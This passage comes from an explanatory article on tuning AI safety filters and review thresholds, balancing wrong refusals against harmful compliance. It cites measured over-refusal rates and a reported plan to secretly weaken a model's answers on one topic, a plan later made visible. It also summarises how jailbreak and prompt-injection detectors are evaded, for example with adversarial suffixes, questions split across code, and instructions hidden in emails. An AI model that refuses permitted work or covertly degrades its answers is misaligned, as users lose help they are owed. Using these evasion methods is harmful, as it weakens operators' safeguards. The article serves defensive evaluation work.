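| Benign requests in the band | 31.1% | 35.1% | 31.1% |
| Harmful requests refused outright | 63.9% | 37.2% | 37.2% |
| Harmful requests in the band | 31.1% | 57.8% | 56.5% |
| Harmful requests answered outright | 5% | 5% | 6.2% |
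| False refusal rate after review | 8.1% | 4.5% | 4.1% |
| Harmful compliance rate after review | 8.1% | 10.8% | 11.9% |

Per 10,000 requests, the full change prevents about 396 wrong refusals and lets through about 4 more harmful requests. So it is worth making only if a harmful answer is less than about 105 times as bad as a wrong refusal. At the ratio of 100 used earlier, the operator would barely gain from it.

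In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured a similar trade-off on real prompts. One of the detectors they tested, MTK, compares the model's internal representation of a prompt with those of known benign and malicious prompts. They used 200 curated instructions to set MTK's cut-off so that it would flag about 5% of benign prompts. On prompts from real chatbot users, the same cut-off flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the benign ones, depending on which of four models it protected. With a sample of only 200, chance could push the rate above 5%, but rarely above about 9%.

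An operator using this filter would get many complaints, and the obvious remedy is to reset the cut-off using real users' prompts. For Llama 2, this reduced the share of benign prompts flagged from 23.6% to 5.4%, but it also reduced average detection across twelve kinds of jailbreak from 96.5% to 57.0%. The original detection rate had depended on a false alarm rate that few services could accept.

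The average also doesn't show how abruptly detection of a single attack can change. SAA, one of the twelve, adds an adversarial suffix to the prompt. After the reset, MTK caught 11.4% of SAA prompts on Llama 2. A slightly lower cut-off caught every SAA prompt and flagged 7.6% of benign prompts. An operator who looks only at the overall rate could miss most attacks of one kind to avoid two percentage points of false refusals.

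### Why the other error moves

The most basic cause is that the scores of benign and harmful requests overlap. In the worked example, 4% of benign requests and 26.7% of harmful ones score between 1.645 and 2.326, so raising the refuse cut-off across that range moves all of these requests out of the refuse band.

Errors in the third action also matter, because it receives the cases that leave the refuse band. A reviewer who is wrong 10% of the time adds 2.7 points to harmful compliance, and one who is wrong 35% of the time adds 9.3 points. The second reviewer also wrongly refuses about a third of the benign requests that the operator wanted answered, so the false refusal rate falls by only 2.6 points instead of 4.

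Limited review capacity links the two cut-offs even though they are at opposite ends of the band. If the operator raises h and leaves ℓ alone, reviewers get about 14% more work. They then either fall behind or spend less time on each case, which is likely to increase their errors on both classes.

Retraining can also reduce one error while increasing another. Suppose the operator retrains the score on its wrong refusals. The average benign score falls from 0 to −0.5 and the average harmful score from 2 to 1.6. The gap between them grows slightly, so the new score separates the classes better. But with the old cut-offs, the service now answers 10.7% of harmful requests outright, up from 5%, and refuses 1.6% of benign ones, down from 5%. Resetting the cut-offs to ℓ = −0.045 and h = 1.145 returns both direct errors to 5%, and the band then holds 27.5% of each class, down from 31.1% before retraining.

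New cut-offs can't undo every side effect of new training data. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 800 malicious reference prompts with ones that resembled SAA attacks. As a control, they replaced the same number with ordinary malicious prompts. Each time, they reset the cut-off to a 5% false positive rate, so any harm from the replacement could only appear as worse detection of other attacks.

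| Protected model | SAA prompts caught, control → SAA-like | Average for the other eleven attacks, control → SAA-like |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0% → 70.6% | 55.5% → 56.4% |
| Llama 3 | 0.2% → 100% | 78.9% → 72.7% |
| Vicuna | 0.9% → 100% | 55.9% → 49.2% |
| Mistral | 35.7% → 32.4% | 41.7% → 9.5% |

On Llama 3 and Vicuna, the new examples enabled detection of an attack that had been missed completely, but moderately weakened detection elsewhere. On Mistral, they made the target attack slightly harder to catch and almost eliminated detection of the others. MTK relies more directly than most classifiers on its reference prompts, so a classifier trained in the normal way may be less affected by new examples. Still, an operator who patches a filter against one attack and retests only that attack would miss any drop in detection of the others.

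### Adding refusals is easier than removing them

RISA, the system that corrects a model's first response, can correct wrong answers more reliably than wrong refusals. It replaces a wrong answer with a fixed refusal, which works every time RISA uses it. To correct a wrong refusal, it asks the model for a second attempt, and the model may refuse again. If RISA intervenes on a share q of the wrong refusals and the second attempt succeeds in a share ρ of those cases, it corrects a share ρq of all wrong refusals.

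Chang and colleagues' results suggest that ρ can be low. Qwen3-4B at first refused 107 of 200 harmless OR-Bench prompts, and RISA triggered a second attempt for 84 of them. When the researchers used only this correction, the refusal rate fell from 55% to 45%, or by about 20 prompts, so only about a quarter of the second attempts succeeded. This figure is rough because RISA's refusal detector and the judge that scored the results sometimes disagree.

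The complete system refused more harmful prompts in all nine combinations of model and test set, but its effect on harmless prompts was mixed. Do-Not-Answer is a collection of questions that a model should decline.

| Share refused, without RISA → with RISA | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful: XSTest | 81% → 93% | 81% → 96% | 78% → 93% |
| Harmful: HarmBench | 68% → 90% | 67% → 98% | 77% → 95% |
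| Harmful: Do-Not-Answer | 63% → 86% | 50% → 94% | 55% → 92% |
| Harmless: OR-Bench | 26% → 24% | 4% → 8% | 55% → 46% |
| Harmless: XSTest | 12% → 15% | 4% → 14% | 7% → 13% |

All nine increases on harmful prompts are statistically significant. Of the six results on harmless prompts, only Qwen3's improvement on OR-Bench and Llama's deterioration on XSTest are significant.

RISA prevented less harm than the gains in refusals suggest. On Do-Not-Answer, Llama without RISA failed to refuse half the prompts, but two judge models rated only 3% of its responses harmful on average. Most of the refusals RISA added there replaced answers that were already safe. HarmBench is a better test of RISA's value, since RISA cut Llama's share of harmful responses there from 29% to 2%.

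Chang and colleagues also tested moving only the refuse cut-off, holding ℓ at 0.15 and raising h in steps from 0.70 to 0.95. Correct refusals on Do-Not-Answer fell by 10 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model, while wrong refusals on OR-Bench and XSTest fell by at most 3 points. The share of responses that the judges rated harmful rose by no more than 3 points on any test set, so here too safety seems to have declined less than correct refusals did.

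The benefit was small partly because the filter had caused few of the wrong refusals. On OR-Bench, RISA with its calibrated cut-offs replaced only 3 of Qwen3's 93 answers with refusals. Qwen3 had produced the other refusals itself, so even an infinitely high h could have restored answers to only 3 of the 200 prompts.

The comply cut-off made more difference for Qwen3. With h held at 0.70, raising ℓ from 0.15 to 0.57 reduced its refusals of OR-Bench prompts from 54% to 46%. Correct refusals fell by at most one point on any of the three harmful sets. The higher ℓ gave the model more second attempts, and few of those went to harmful prompts. An operator who responds to complaints by raising h without checking which component refused may lose a good deal of protection while barely reducing unnecessary refusals.

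### When both errors can fall

The most dependable way to reduce both errors is to use a score that better separates harmful requests from harmless ones. If the average harmful score in the worked example rises from 2 to 3, harmful compliance at a 5% false refusal rate falls from 36.1% to 8.8%. The operator could instead reduce both errors by setting a single cut-off at 2, which gives 2.3% false refusals and 15.9% harmful compliance. With two cut-offs and direct errors of 5%, the middle band sent for review shrinks from 31.1% of each class to 3.8%.

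A filter can also improve because it sees more context. Attackers have hidden a question by spreading its words across the functions of a computer program and asking the model to join them up. A classifier that reads only the prompt may find nothing wrong, but the question often becomes recognisable once the model starts to answer. The 2026 version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which mainly screen for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, therefore judges the prompt and the response together. Cunningham and colleagues compared four versions:

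| System | Production queries refused | Serious weaknesses testers found | Computing cost relative to the oldest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 100% |
| One classifier that reads both | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 150% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5% |

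The three newer systems refused fewer queries than the oldest one, and testers found 8 serious weaknesses in them across a total of about 993,000 attempts. The evidence that both kinds of error fell is modest because the counts are small and the testers' questions and rewards also changed between rounds.

The last step looks more like an ordinary trade-off. The final system refused 0.050% of queries, up from 0.036% for the previous system, and had a lower rate of weaknesses. However, a single weakness is too few to establish that it was more robust.

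Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with 0.38% for the first Constitutional Classifiers, although the two figures measure different things. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, a net increase of about 19 refusals. The 0.05% is the share of individual queries that the newer system would have refused, and a conversation can contain many queries. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the older design, its production refusal rate was 0.073%. The new design can therefore account for the fall from 0.073% to 0.050%, but other changes or the method of counting must explain the rest of the gap from 0.38%. All these rates include correct refusals, so they are upper limits on the share of queries that the classifiers wrongly refused.

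Retuning can also help when the original cut-offs were badly chosen. Cognetti and Krishnamachari improved on their original pair for Jev, 0.30 and 0.90, by searching for both cut-offs and the one for reviewed responses together. One of the best combinations was 0.60 and 0.78, with 0.43 for the response. It still refused 10 of 250 safe prompts, but it answered 27 of 720 harmful prompts instead of 40 and sent 28 responses to review instead of 79.

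The original band had sent many requests to a reviewer that was barely better than chance. With a lower h, the first score was enough to refuse harmful requests that this reviewer had been letting through. With a higher ℓ, some harmless requests skipped a review that could only have led to their being wrongly refused. The improvement is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the search for new cut-offs used the same prompts as the test.

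### When the attacks change

A filter can get worse without any change to its settings. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set cut-offs for three published prompt-injection classifiers so that each flagged 1% of benign prompts on a standard test set. He then kept the cut-offs fixed and changed the inputs. He did the same with Qwen2.5-7B, a general language model used as a judge.

On familiar jailbreak prompts, the three classifiers missed between 1% and 14% of attacks. They did far worse on instructions, hidden in emails and tables, that change the form of the model's output, for example to a cipher or another language. The table compares results on the standard test set and on these hidden instructions.

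| Detector | AUROC | Attacks missed | Benign inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.882 → 0.424 | 54.8% → 69.3% | 1.0% → 39.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.942 → 0.625 | 53.2% → 69.3% | 1.0% → 14.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 0.777 → 0.585 | 83.7% → 96.7% | 1.0% → 2.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 0.960 → 0.909 | 31.2% → 80.5% | 1.0% → 0.1% |

Changing the cut-off helps only if the score still separates harmful inputs from harmless ones. ProtectAI's classifier flags a larger share of ordinary documents than of documents with a hidden attack, and its AUROC is below 0.5. Raising its cut-off would let more attacks through and lowering it would block more ordinary documents, so the operator needs a different detector for this kind of input. The larger Prompt Guard is only a little better.

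The judge still ranks most attacks above most benign documents, but all its scores have shifted down, so the old cut-off is too high. Biswas calls this a pure calibration failure. A new cut-off should help, since the judge now flags only one benign document in a thousand, but it may help less than you would expect from an AUROC of 0.909. If attack and benign scores followed bell curves of equal width with that AUROC, a cut-off that flagged 1% of benign documents would still miss about two-thirds of the attacks.

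Biswas puts most weight on a different result, that missed attacks score 0.01 or less on average. This is largely a consequence of his method, because an attack counts as missed only if it scores below the classifier's cut-off, and the cut-offs were between 0.004 and 0.028. Still, an operator who uses a conventional cut-off such as 0.5 would catch none of these attacks by lowering it to 0.4 or even 0.1, or by adding a middle band that starts at 0.1.

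### When the model changes

A new answering model can change the error rates even if the filter in front of it stays the same. Without RISA, Llama-3.2-3B refused 4% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts and Qwen3-4B refused 55%. A company that switched from Llama to Qwen would get many more complaints, and changing its cut-offs could not remove the refusals that come from the model itself. A probe needs retraining for the new model as well as new cut-offs.

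The scoring model can also change. Cognetti and Krishnamachari called Jev under the name "jev-latest", and a name like this usually points to the newest version. That is fine for a one-off experiment, but a service should request a fixed version, or its scores may shift when nobody is checking the cut-offs.

Complying with a request that should have been refused also does more harm when the model is more capable, which justifies lower cut-offs. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with unusually strict filters. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* attributes the strictness to the fact that Fable 5 is based on Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had kept from the general public because of its hacking ability. Requests that the filters block go to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, so a false alarm inconveniences the user less than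 a refusal would.

According to IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic expected fewer than 5% of sessions to trigger this fallback, but complaints about false alarms began within hours. An immunologist said that standard cancer terminology had set off the filters. In the Understanding AI article, the question "What is protein?" triggered the fallback but got a normal answer soon afterwards. This change could have come from a higher cut-off, a retrained classifier or a narrower definition of a forbidden topic, and one question isn't enough to tell which.

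Another change at the same launch went in the opposite direction. Anthropic had planned to secretly weaken Fable 5's answers to requests for help developing frontier language models, but made this safeguard visible after protests. LeoDex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash* quotes the company as saying that invisible safeguards "can be targeted more narrowly" and cause very few false positives. Users can get round a visible safeguard more easily, so its classifier has to cover more requests. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined the classifiers against new threats. Changing what happens after a request is flagged can therefore affect where the cut-off should be, because it changes what attackers can learn.

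In a post about Fable 5's biology safeguards, Anthropic explains that starting with a very broad classifier allowed it to release the model while it kept working on the safeguards. As of September 2026, an Anthropic help page lists biology among the categories with the lowest false positive rates. Starting strict and loosening later makes sense when missing a harmful request could be catastrophic and a wrong refusal only sends the user to a weaker model. But raising the cut-off would also lower the false positive rate, so an outsider would need the miss rate from before and after to tell whether the classifier improved.

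### A retuning procedure

An operator can use the same steps for any of these changes, including a change that looks too small to need them.

1. **Find out which component caused the errors.** Label a sample of the complaints and a random sample of refusals, and record whether the filter, the reviewer or the model refused each request. Do the same for harmful requests that got through. If the model caused most of the wrong refusals, leave h where it is.

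2. **Plot both error rates before and after the change.** Run the old and new systems on the same requests and draw the trade-off curve for each, counting the errors of the third action. Mark both operating points. If the new point lies on the old curve, the change has only exchanged one error for the other. That may be what the operator wants, but it should be a deliberate choice.

3. **Compare the systems at a matched budget.** Give both the same false refusal rate and the same review load, then compare harmful compliance for each kind of attack. Include the attacks that the change was not meant to address, since these are where MTK lost detection.

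4. **Count the requests on which the systems disagree.** Suppose that out of 1,000 harmful requests, the new system catches 30 that the old one missed and misses 12 that the old one caught. The harmful compliance rate has fallen by 1.8 points. If the two systems were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 12 would occur less than 1% of the time, so the improvement is probably real. With a split of 5 to 2, it could easily be luck.

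5. **Retest on fresh held-out data.** Complaints and newly discovered attacks belong in the tuning data, so the final test needs other examples. Even a fresh choice of cut-off can overshoot its budget on new requests, as it did for Jev.

6. **Run the new system in shadow mode.** It then scores live traffic without affecting users, as Anthropic's final system did for a month. Record the refusal rate and the review load. Have reviewers decide a sample of cases from the new middle band, and measure their errors again, because these cases differ from the ones they used to see.

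7. **Set the conditions for rollback before launch.** A service that receives 100,000 requests a day and normally refuses 0.05% of them expects about 50 refusals, and chance alone would very rarely produce more than 75. A higher count should lead someone to look at the refused requests, since a wave of real attacks would also raise it. The refusal count is no guide to harmful compliance. For that, the operator can send a private set of known attacks through the live system every day, and roll back if detection of any one kind falls below an agreed level. The score, its calibration, both cut-offs and the reviewer's instructions should be stored as a single version, so that a rollback restores all of them together.
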